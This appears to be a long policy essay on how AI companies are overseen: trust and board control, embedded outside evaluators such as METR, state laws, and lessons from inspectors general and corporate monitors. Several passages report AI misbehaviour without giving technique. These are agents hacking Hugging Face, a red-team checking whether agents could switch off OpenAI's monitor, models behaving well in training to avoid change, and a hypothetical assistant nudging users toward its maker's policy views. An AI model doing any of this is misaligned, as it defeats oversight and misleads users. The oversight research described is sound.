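The trust already protected Anthropic from impatient investors by electing most of the directors. The Class F share adds control that the trust lacks, over the remaining seats and over general votes. This could matter in a takeover, but a board normally has to approve a merger before shareholders vote on it, so directors elected by the trust could already refuse one. Much of what the new share adds is protection for the founders, including from the trust if employees support the founders.

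Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that could be used to argue for founder control. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. The gap may exist because investors accept weak voting rights only from companies they already expect to do well. Share prices also don't measure whether founders used their power responsibly.

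Giving shareholders more votes would not do much to encourage research into Anthropic's power either. Shareholders benefit if the company dominates its market or persuades legislators to pass favourable laws, so they have little reason to demand critical studies of these subjects. They would be more useful against a chief executive who used the company's models for private purposes, because that could cost them money.

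The trustees are better placed to weigh the public's interest, but the arrangement depends heavily on who they are. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls it a gamble on their character. He says the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. The current trustees' experience in economics, health and national security might suit an inquiry into the company's power better than one into the behaviour of its models.

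### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's overseers have more direct powers. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of the commercial company but can appoint and remove all its directors. OpenAI confirmed this authority in an agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025, when it restructured the business. Under the agreement, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds.

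A report critical of the chief executive, Sam Altman, could therefore go to a committee able to impose serious consequences on him. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote. But many of the foundation's other directors also serve on the commercial board, so they would be supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the profits at stake could sway them.

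The committee's power to halt releases also suits some subjects better than others. The committee could use it if Altman had bypassed a safety test, but halting a release would be a strange response to a report on OpenAI's lobbying, and the committee might reasonably say that lobbying was not its job. For ordinary releases, an internal group assesses the risks and makes recommendations, but Altman or someone he designates decides. To stop one, the committee has to notice a problem and intervene.

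OpenAI also shows that a board can have the legal power to remove a chief executive and still be unable to make the removal last. On 17 November 2023 its directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted, investors put pressure on the board, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about safety. Schuett uses the episode to show how much can depend on what executives tell directors, but does not claim that internal auditors would have changed the result. Auditors might at least have given the directors evidence that employees and investors could examine before choosing a side.

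At Anthropic, employees' support for the founders could also have formal force, because employees and founders together can overrule the trust. To act against a founder, either company's board would probably have to persuade the staff, and it could not do that with a report it had kept secret.

Google DeepMind has no comparable foundation or trust. It is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so its chief executive has superiors outside the laboratory. He is therefore easier to investigate than the head of an independent company. Alphabet's audit committee could order an inquiry, and Alphabet's executives could enforce the result without first getting the support of the laboratory's staff.

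The advantage disappears if the report concerns Alphabet's own power. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council is made up of Alphabet employees, and when Schuett examined it, it mostly dealt with applying the company's ethical principles. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of its votes through shares with ten votes each. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking more independence from Google, including a separate legal structure, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

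## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

A company's directors and trustees learn most of what they know about it from its staff. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has access comparable to an employee's inside an AI company, and so can read its records and question its staff directly. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators permanently, and a first team started work there in October.

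### What Anthropic agreed to

Amodei announced the plan in an essay on 12 September. That week Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned and publicly warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Amodei asked every frontier developer to do the same, but committed Anthropic without waiting for the others.

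The October team came from the nonprofit METR. Its six members received equipment, workspace and access to internal tools from the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes giving evaluators access so that they can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about building and releasing it, and talk to employees. An outside tester who receives only the finished model would not learn that staff had dropped an inconvenient test or overruled a colleague's objection. But six people cannot follow everything at a company with thousands of employees, so what they find depends heavily on where they choose to look.

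Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists requirements for evaluators, including expertise and independence. Evaluators should understand how tests can mislead, for instance when a model behaves well in training only to avoid being changed. They should also hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. The independence requirement covers evaluators' interests but not who chooses them. Anthropic chose METR and Accenture itself, whereas the audit committee of a listed company must choose the firm that audits the accounts.

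Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can redact non-public information, which includes almost everything an embedded evaluator sees. METR negotiated the right to tell readers that Anthropic has redacted something and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. Unlike the academics in Meta's election study, METR at least sees the evidence before the company withholds it from readers.

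### Who pays whom

METR does not accept cash from AI companies for its evaluations, so it does not lose income when a company dislikes its report. But it does accept free tokens, which let it use the companies' models without paying. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided them. Testing models takes a great deal of computing, so these tokens are worth real money.

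Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Part of the argument concerns indirect funding. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI nonprofits whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, supported the organisation from which METR split off. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research institute RAND that Coefficient Giving had financed. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant this money for METR, but admits having no proof.

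METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. This is a serious objection even if everyone involved is honest, because people are slow to suspect their friends. It would be easier to dismiss if an outside firm had checked METR's conflicts of interest, as Gyges proposes.

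Accenture has a different problem. Its AI subsidiary, Faculty, leads the partnership, which covers tests of Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. These sums are not fees that one company pays the other. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

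If Anthropic pays Accenture for evaluations, Accenture has the usual auditor's incentive to keep a client happy. If Accenture funds them itself, it will presumably want to recover the money from other business, some of which depends on Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to bring Claude to large businesses, for which Accenture planned to train about 30,000 staff. Accenture has annual revenue of roughly $70 billion and would easily survive losing Anthropic, but its Claude consultants would suffer if their colleagues at Faculty published a damning report about Claude.

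The two evaluators also differ enormously in scale. Spread evenly, each company's minimum investment comes to

$1 billion ÷ 5 = $200 million a year.

When METR (2025) appealed for donations, it said it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its main lines of work, a fortieth of that sum. Gyges puts METR's total staff at about 35. A statement quoted in *The situation we are in* describes METR and other independent groups as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. A company that wants thorough evaluation therefore has a practical reason to hire a large consultancy, even though METR has fewer commercial ties to the company.

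Neither evaluator can force Anthropic to keep giving it access. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Gyges replies that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, while METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them. METR could announce that it had been expelled, and the prospect of embarrassment might deter Anthropic from expelling it. That threat would probably work better against expulsion than against a gradual reduction in access, which Anthropic could justify on security grounds.

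Amodei (2026) has since proposed making the arrangement compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* includes embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of AI development. A statute could stop a company from ending the evaluators' access when their work became inconvenient. It would have to specify who appoints the evaluators, or companies could comply by choosing those least likely to challenge them.

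### METR's reviews of the risk reports

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has repeatedly agreed with that conclusion but criticised the argument for it, which is some evidence against the charge that METR simply approves what Anthropic writes.

The pattern began before the embedded team arrived. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including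 METR's own tests, that the model could not do research unaided in the key fields.

METR's next major review was of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophe from *misaligned* models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR began the review before Anthropic offered employee-like access and worked only from the internal version of the report. Under these older terms, Anthropic could veto the review altogether. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks before publication on 20 October.

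The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause such harm, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their conclusion may not hold for later models, because Anthropic expects each generation to be more capable than the last.

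The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for omitting them, since they could help someone evade the monitoring. But the omission made the company look better, and outsiders know this only because METR read both versions. Philadelphia's police auditors had a similar experience when they moved from investigators' memos to full case files.

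The first results under the new access appeared on 5 November, in two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold at which Anthropic's policy calls for an early warning.

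The disagreement was partly about wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

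At that rate, research that once took a year would take

365 ÷ 1.97 ≈ 185 days,

less than three days longer than at exactly double speed. The public sentence was accurate as a central estimate, but a reader could have taken "not yet" to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator without the private version could not have made that criticism.

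In the companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators stated their highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation.

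Anthropic removed nothing when it had a veto but removed a great deal when it had given one up, probably because the later evaluators had seen more. With deep access, evaluators can reach better-informed conclusions, but outsiders are less able to check them.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish their methods and as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and notice a weak investigation. If evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether a company hired friendly ones. Other developers also need the details to copy a safety practice that works. This argument directly conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, although a method of monitoring models is easier to share than a method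 of training them faster.

### Shorter visits to OpenAI

OpenAI has also given METR deep access for limited periods. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tested OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its own AI agents. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, they could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation, and the instructions given to the monitoring software. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

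The pair estimated what share of the agents' activity OpenAI was monitoring, examined whether an agent could switch the system off, and found several new vulnerabilities. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff, and METR published an account of the exercise in October. Telling the company first makes sense for security flaws, which it should fix before outsiders read about them.

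METR had also worked with OpenAI earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In August METR also published a brief investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Cotra writes that the report explained its methods but did not include the team's prompts or code.

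All three projects began before Amodei's September essay. They show that OpenAI can give outsiders access to sensitive systems without disaster, but not that it has since created a permanent post for them. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Anthropic describes it, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could meet the wording of that pledge with only a three-week visit each summer, and even excellent evaluators might then miss what happened during the rest of the year.

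### Levels of assurance

Companies can describe very different exercises as independent evaluation. METR once had to correct the impression that it had audited GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes that early work as informal pilots or research collaborations and says it provided no meaningful oversight, partly because METR did it under non-disclosure agreements.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a common scale for audits, which it defines as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep, secure access to non-public information. They would examine the company's products on sale as well as its internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes decisions about safety.

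The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, and readers can have more confidence in findings at higher levels. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top levels are a longer-term aim because the industry still has to develop the technical means of reaching them. The scale would make it harder for a company to describe a brief test and a long investigation in the same terms.

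The proposal's backers worry that audits may become a box-ticking exercise or fall behind the technology. They also want many more auditors without a drop in quality. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

Cotra doubts that the field is ready to verify much. It has no settled methods for testing whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies' claims about this risk are too vague to prove or disprove. She thinks outsiders should first investigate and produce evidence, as scientists do. The two approaches are compatible if auditors check the claims that are already precise, such as whether a company restricts access to an unreleased model, while researchers work on the rest.

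### What three states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but the law does not require an independent audit.

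SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly, though they need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. These protections would probably not cover embedded evaluators, because the developer doesn't employ them.

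New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York's general whistleblower law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

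Illinois has gone further on audits with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. It was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), says the audits will begin in 2028. From then on, a developer will no longer be able to choose to stop being audited, although it may still have some choice of auditor.

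Congress could override these laws. A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Mowshowitz was not convinced that the draft was better than passing nothing. Amodei defended Anthropic's overall record, including its support for SB 53, but agreed that the company could have handled the draft better.

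### Safety and the company's own power

The subjects of these arrangements are all some form of safety or security:

| Arrangement | Stated subject | Closest it comes to the company's own power |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Safety practices, alignment and incidents | Seeing who decides how to build and release models |
| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Misalignment, automated research, biological and chemical weapons | The speed of internal research, and misalignment that someone engineers deliberately |
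| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Safety and security claims and practices | Internal use of AI, and how the company makes safety decisions |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks | Catastrophic risks from internal use |

Market share and lobbying are not on the list, though leaders' control over the models comes closer to being covered. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that there is little risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, a category that could cover a model secretly trained to serve one executive. An evaluator checking that claim would have a good reason to ask who can alter a model's training without a colleague noticing.

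California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" more narrowly than the phrase may suggest. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. If a chief executive secretly used a model to influence an election, the executive would be supervising the model and it would remain under the developer's control. Unless weapons were involved, that use would therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage it did. Other laws might forbid it, but it would not appear in the incident reports that SB 53 requires.

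There are good reasons for outside evaluators to begin with safety. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon could cause irreversible harm within weeks, while a company's political influence usually grows slowly enough for journalists and competition authorities to study. METR's staff know how to test models but have no special expertise in defining a market for a competition case. A narrow remit also makes it easier for a company to admit outsiders, and it already gives six people more than enough work.

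Once outside evaluators are inside an AI company, they can use some of the same evidence to check how it oversees its models and whether its leaders follow its rules. For example, the records an evaluator needs to check whether anyone is monitoring an internal model could also reveal that a founder had bypassed an approval rule.

The objection is that evaluators may see such evidence but have no duty to look for it or report it. A safety evaluator would probably mention that one executive can override every control, but one who noticed Anthropic's lobbyists telling Congress something its researchers doubt might reasonably decide that this was outside the remit. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei wrote that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society". Embedded evaluators with a safety remit offer only weak protection against corporate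 power, because a company could pass all their tests and still dominate its market and write the laws that govern it.

The lack of an agreed standard for corporate power, which also hampers internal auditors, does not justify the narrow remit. As Cotra argues, METR produces useful findings about how humans might lose control of AI, even though that field has few settled methods.

A wider remit would not be enough under the current redaction rules. METR's work on research speed bears directly on Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and so on its market position. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence because it could help those rivals. The same reason would apply to much of what an evaluator could discover about the company's market power, since competitors would usually like to have the facts that explain a lead.

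## Which features would protect research into a company's own power

Redaction is the weak point of METR's arrangement with Anthropic, and each of the older institutions has its own. The table compares them and the Anthropic Institute on the six conditions of independence.

| | Federal inspector general | Internal audit | Police internal affairs | Meta's Oversight Board | Anthropic Institute | METR at Anthropic |
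|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes | Usually the president, who owes Congress notice and reasons for a removal | The board | Police commanders | The Board and its trustees, but Meta picks the trustees | Anthropic | METR picks its staff, but Anthropic chose METR |
| Who sets the budget | Congress | The board | The police department | Meta, in instalments | Anthropic, with no published figure | Donors, though AI companies supply free tokens |
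| Who picks the subjects | The inspector general | The chief auditor, with the board's approval | Mostly complainants | The Board, within content cases | Anthropic | METR, within a safety remit |
| What the investigator can see | All agency records, by law | Company records, if the board backs the auditor | Police files, footage and interviews | The case file and whatever else Meta agrees to supply | No published rule | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see |
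| Who decides on publication | The law sets dates for regular reports | The board, which seldom publishes | The department, within local law | The Board | No published rule | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
| Who must respond | The agency | Managers and the board, in private | The police chief | Meta | Nobody, on the published terms | Nobody, on the published terms |

The IG has the best formal protection, because Congress wrote a rule for every row of the table. The police internal affairs unit does badly in most rows, but complainants bring it cases, so a chief cannot keep it idle by never suggesting anything to investigate.

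An AI company can sign a contract to protect its researchers, though it cannot pass a statute. New York City and the US Justice Department have long experience with investigators who work inside private companies under contract.

### Private inspectors general in New York

In the 1980s the Mafia controlled much of New York's construction industry. In 1989 a state task force proposed that contractors on public projects worth more than $5 million should hire a private firm of investigators and auditors, and set aside at least 2% of the project's cost to pay for it. The minimum funding for oversight would therefore grow with the cost of the project.

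The New York State Bar Association's *The Independent Private Sector Inspector General* (1994) turned the proposal into a general model. A company can hire such an inspector, or a court or agency can impose one. Either way, a public agency must certify the inspector, who must be free to report crimes without the company's permission. The association warned that an inspector without detached judgement might provide "no more than a facade of legitimacy". That warning deserves more weight than the association's enthusiasm for the model, because its working group included firms that stood to gain business from it.

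New York City's Department of Investigation has run a similar programme since 1996. *Testimony of DOI Commissioner Jocelyn E. Strauber on Vendor Accountability* (Strauber, 2025) describes two versions. On some large projects, such as the city's new jails, the city pays for a monitor. When a contractor with a record of misconduct wants city work, the contractor pays for the monitor, but the department selects the monitor and receives the reports. These arrangements usually last three years, and the department can extend them.

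A monitor is examining whether two owners of the landscaping company Dragonetti Brothers have really given up control of it, which is close to what a study of an AI company's founders would have to establish. Prosecutors charged the company and two of its principals, Nicholas and Vito Dragonetti, with offences including insurance fraud, though the charges against Vito concerned his work at another company. All three pleaded guilty in 2022. The parks department still wanted the company to prune the city's trees, but under the monitoring agreement the two men had to give up their jobs, their access to the bank accounts and control of their voting shares. For two of the first three years, the department doubted that they had fully withdrawn, and it extended the monitoring to 2027. The monitor could investigate their influence because the agreement listed what they had to give up.

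Monitors have a financial reason to go easy on a contractor that pays them. Walter Mack, a monitor who once ran internal affairs for the New York police, asked in City Limits whether someone earning up to $100,000 a month would risk that income. Some monitors still find serious wrongdoing. One flagged irregularities in $200 million of electrical contracts for a water-filtration plant and other sites, and the contractor paid $10 million to resolve the case.

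A monitor can also do good work that nobody acts on. The Teamsters union hired the former prosecutor Ed Stier in 1999, while it was lobbying to end federal oversight. City Limits reports that he quit the lucrative job in 2004 because the union's leaders would not make the changes he thought necessary.

Evidence on the New York model consists mostly of such cases. *Building Clean* (Moore and Tumin, 1996) credits the inspector general of the city's School Construction Authority, whose strategy included private monitors, with effective measures against organised crime. But it is only a preliminary assessment of one office, and federal prosecutors were pursuing the Mafia at the same time.

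### Corporate monitors in criminal settlements

Researchers have better data on corporate monitors. Prosecutors sometimes agree not to prosecute a company if it pays a penalty and reforms, and they may require it to accept a monitor to check the reforms. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025), by the then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, sets out the department's current rules. The company nominates three to five candidates and says which it prefers, and the department chooses. The company pays the monitor within a budget the department approves, and must promise not to employ the monitor for two years afterwards.

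*Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) examines 193 agreements that listed companies made with prosecutors between 2001 and 2019, 59 of which required a monitor. It counts each company's later violations of any kind, from pollution to bribery, and compares how the numbers changed at companies with and without a monitor.

While the monitor was on site, companies committed 18% to 25% fewer violations than companies without one. The average company in the sample had 46 violations over the whole period, so the reduction is about 8 to 12 violations. After the monitor left, violations returned to their old level.

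Prosecutors tend to impose monitors in more severe cases, so companies with monitors may differ from those without in ways the data do not capture. The result held when Gallo and colleagues matched companies on their governance and on the text of their agreements. They also considered whether regulators had stopped looking while a monitor was present, but found no fall in environmental inspections. Monitors who stayed longer, or who had done similar work before, left more lasting changes in how executives talked about ethics on calls with investors, though this is weak evidence of how the executives behaved.

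Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke University, also concludes in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the effects often fade. If the same is true of AI companies, a single inquiry into the founders' control over the models would do little good after it ended.

Monitors' reports seldom reach the public. The bank HSBC accepted a monitor as part of a settlement over money laundering, and a member of the public asked a court to release the monitor's report. The judge agreed, with some redactions. HSBC and the Justice Department both appealed, as Skadden's *Second Circuit Upholds Prosecutorial Discretion in Deferred Prosecution Agreements* (2017) describes. The Second Circuit appeals court ruled in *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017) that the report was not a court document, so the public had no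 right to it.

Some companies have published monitors' findings because they had already committed to do so. Volkswagen's criminal settlement over its diesel emissions required publication. The utility responsible for the Three Mile Island nuclear plant promised to release Stier's full report before it knew what he would find, and he found more misconduct than federal investigators had.

A company that cannot remove an investigator can still lobby whoever can. The government, for example, can dismiss a corporate monitor, though the monitored company cannot. *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the mining company Glencore paid $142 million for two monitors in 2023 and 2024. Prosecutors used their "sole discretion" to end the arrangement early in March 2025, according to *DOJ cuts short oversight of energy behemoth Glencore in bribery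 case* (Northey, 2025). A source quoted in *US Justice Department is reviewing corporate monitorships, sources say* (Prentice and Lynch, 2025) said other companies were pressing the Justice Department to drop their monitors too.

### What an AI company could copy

An inspector general can take a grievance to Congress, which can change the law, and a monitor can go to prosecutors, who can revive the charges. If an AI company has broken no law, there are no charges to revive. Anthropic's trust elects most of the directors, but the company's share classes allow the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. State regulators can receive reports about catastrophic risks, but most questions about a company's power fall outside that category.

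A company's nearest substitute for Congress would be two outside overseers independent of each other, such as a trust and a regulator with a wider remit. The head of research should be able to write to both without asking permission. Congress did not enforce its own rule after the 2025 removals of inspectors general, so relying on a single overseer would be unwise.

Protection against removal is easy to write into an employment contract but hard to enforce. A company could give its head of research a fixed term that only a committee of outside directors can end early, and require the committee to send its reasons to the overseers. But courts rarely order an employer to keep someone it wants to dismiss, and usually award money instead, so the contract should also protect the work. A deputy should take over automatically, and no report should wait for a permanent successor.

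The office of New York's police inspector general shows the danger of leaving the top post vacant. The office had 37 staff under an earlier mayor. Its head resigned in December 2025, and the city was only beginning to look for a replacement the following spring, according to Streetsblog's *Mayor Mamdani Is Not Doing Enough on NYPD Oversight* (2026). By then, the office had released no findings on new police practices since January 2025.

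Money committed in advance is the easiest feature to copy, because a company can set money aside irrevocably without legislation. The trust behind Meta's Oversight Board protected the money Meta had already paid in but did not guarantee the next instalment. A company could avoid a sudden loss of funding by topping up a five-year fund every year, so that if it stopped paying, the research would still be funded for four years. It would also have to commit computing power and access to models, because researchers cannot buy access to a system that the company does not sell.

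Researchers' access to evidence depends on what happens when someone refuses them. In Meta's election study, the academics had "independence by permission" and nobody to appeal to. METR's access to Anthropic is much deeper, but Anthropic can still withdraw it. A company could list the records its researchers may see, including logs of instructions to unreleased models, and require anyone who refuses a request to explain why in writing to the outside directors. That would deter casual obstruction, but a determined chief executive would risk little more than the directors' displeasure, because an employee cannot realistically sue the company for its logs. Only a statute, like the one that gives IGs their access, would let a court decide these disputes.

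A publication deadline is well suited to research into a company's own power because it can apply without agreement on how much power is too much. An agency head has 90 days to forward and publish an IG's six-monthly report. An AI company could accept the same limit, with redactions for genuine secrets but no extensions. It should also announce each study when the work begins, because otherwise it could avoid the deadline by keeping the report unfinished.

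Root Martinez suggests in Duke Law's *Scholarship Spotlight* (2023) that monitors write a brief public report and keep the detailed one confidential. She worries that if companies had to publish the existing reports, monitors would start giving their findings orally. Her proposal suits an AI developer with real secrets, as long as the researchers write the public version.

The duty to respond is the hardest feature to transfer. Cynthia Cooper's findings at WorldCom forced the board to act because they showed that the company had broken an accounting rule. A police complaint alleges that an officer broke a rule, and there is usually an injured person who wants an answer. If an AI assistant nudges 100 million people slightly towards its maker's view of a bill, no single user is harmed enough to complain, and the nudge may not break any law.

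A company can still promise to answer each finding publicly, with reasons, as Meta does with the Board's recommendations. Police investigators in the eight-city study sustained more complaints where citizens could review their decisions, so public scrutiny may influence decisions even when the public cannot give orders. The company's directors could go further and set a threshold before they see any results. For instance, they might decide that the company will correct its assistant if tests show a lean of more than five percentage points towards the company's own policies. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but the directors could enforce it.

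### Legal privilege

Executives may be able to keep a report secret without openly suppressing it by classifying it as legal advice. In the United States, attorney–client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer, even from a court, if the client was seeking legal advice. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that the privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers during an internal investigation. The company owns the privilege and its management normally decides whether to waive it, so a researcher has no right to publish privileged interviews in the public interest.

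Attorney-client privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, so a lawyer cannot make a server log secret by attaching it to an email. But in a 2014 case about the contractor KBR, a federal appeals court held that an internal investigation can be privileged if legal advice was one of its significant purposes, even if the company also had other reasons for it. A company therefore has a much better claim to privilege if its general counsel commissions a study at the outset than if the general counsel gets involved only after the draft is finished.

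Companies have legitimate reasons to guard the privilege. If they show a privileged document to an outsider, they usually lose the right to withhold it from people who sue them. The government has also pressed companies to give up the privilege. As Gallo and colleagues note, a 2003 Justice Department memo made whether a company had waived it a factor in deciding whether to charge that company. The department later abandoned that policy.

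The bar association said private inspectors would need standards on privilege, among other subjects. One useful rule comes from the *Inspector General Act of 1978*, under which an IG gets legal advice from a lawyer who reports to that IG or to another one. An AI company's research office could also have its own lawyer, and its charter could state that it does research for publication. The office could put any legal questions in a separate memo, which the company could keep confidential without withholding the research. These measures would weaken any later claim that the research is privileged, though the company's lawyers could still argue about individual passages.

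### A hypothetical finding

Suppose a research office at an AI company tests whether the company's assistant favours the company's policy positions. The office writes 2,000 questions about AI bills. Each has two defensible answers, one of which matches what the company's lobbyists tell legislators. The assistant chooses the company's answer 64% of the time, while rival assistants do so 52% of the time.

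If the assistant were indifferent and the questions were independent of each other, chance would usually move the result by no more than

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.022,

or about two percentage points either side of 50%. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for 64%. The lean could still be innocent. The assistant may have learned from the company's own policy papers, or from staff who wrote its training examples and sincerely share the company's views. It is also possible that the company's positions are better and the rivals' assistants are wrong. To find the cause, the office would need to see the training records.

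In the weak design, the office reports to the executive who runs public policy, gets its budget one year at a time, and needs the legal department's approval to publish. That executive can dismiss the office's head at any time. In the strong design, the office has a five-year fund, its own lawyer, two outside overseers and a 90-day publication deadline. It also announced the study at the start. Only outside directors can dismiss its head, and they must give the overseers 30 days' notice and their reasons.

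| Pressure | Weak design | Strong design |
|---|---|---|
| Budget cut | The office cannot afford to repeat the test on the next model | The fund pays for the repeat, if the office still has access to the model |
| Claim of legal privilege | The draft stays with the lawyers | The main result appears on time, perhaps without some material on its cause |
| Head's dismissal | The study ends in a reorganisation | The deputy finishes it and the overseers learn why the head left |

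The budget cut would probably come first, because it needs the least explanation. Under the weak design, the executive halves next year's money and says that every team must save. The office may be able to publish its original result, but the company can reply that the result concerns an old model. Under the strong design, if the office costs $8 million a year, it starts with

5 × $8 million = $40 million.

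If the company refuses to top up the fund after the first year, the remaining $32 million will last four more years. Executives could try to withhold computing power from the office instead, so the commitment has to cover computing power too.

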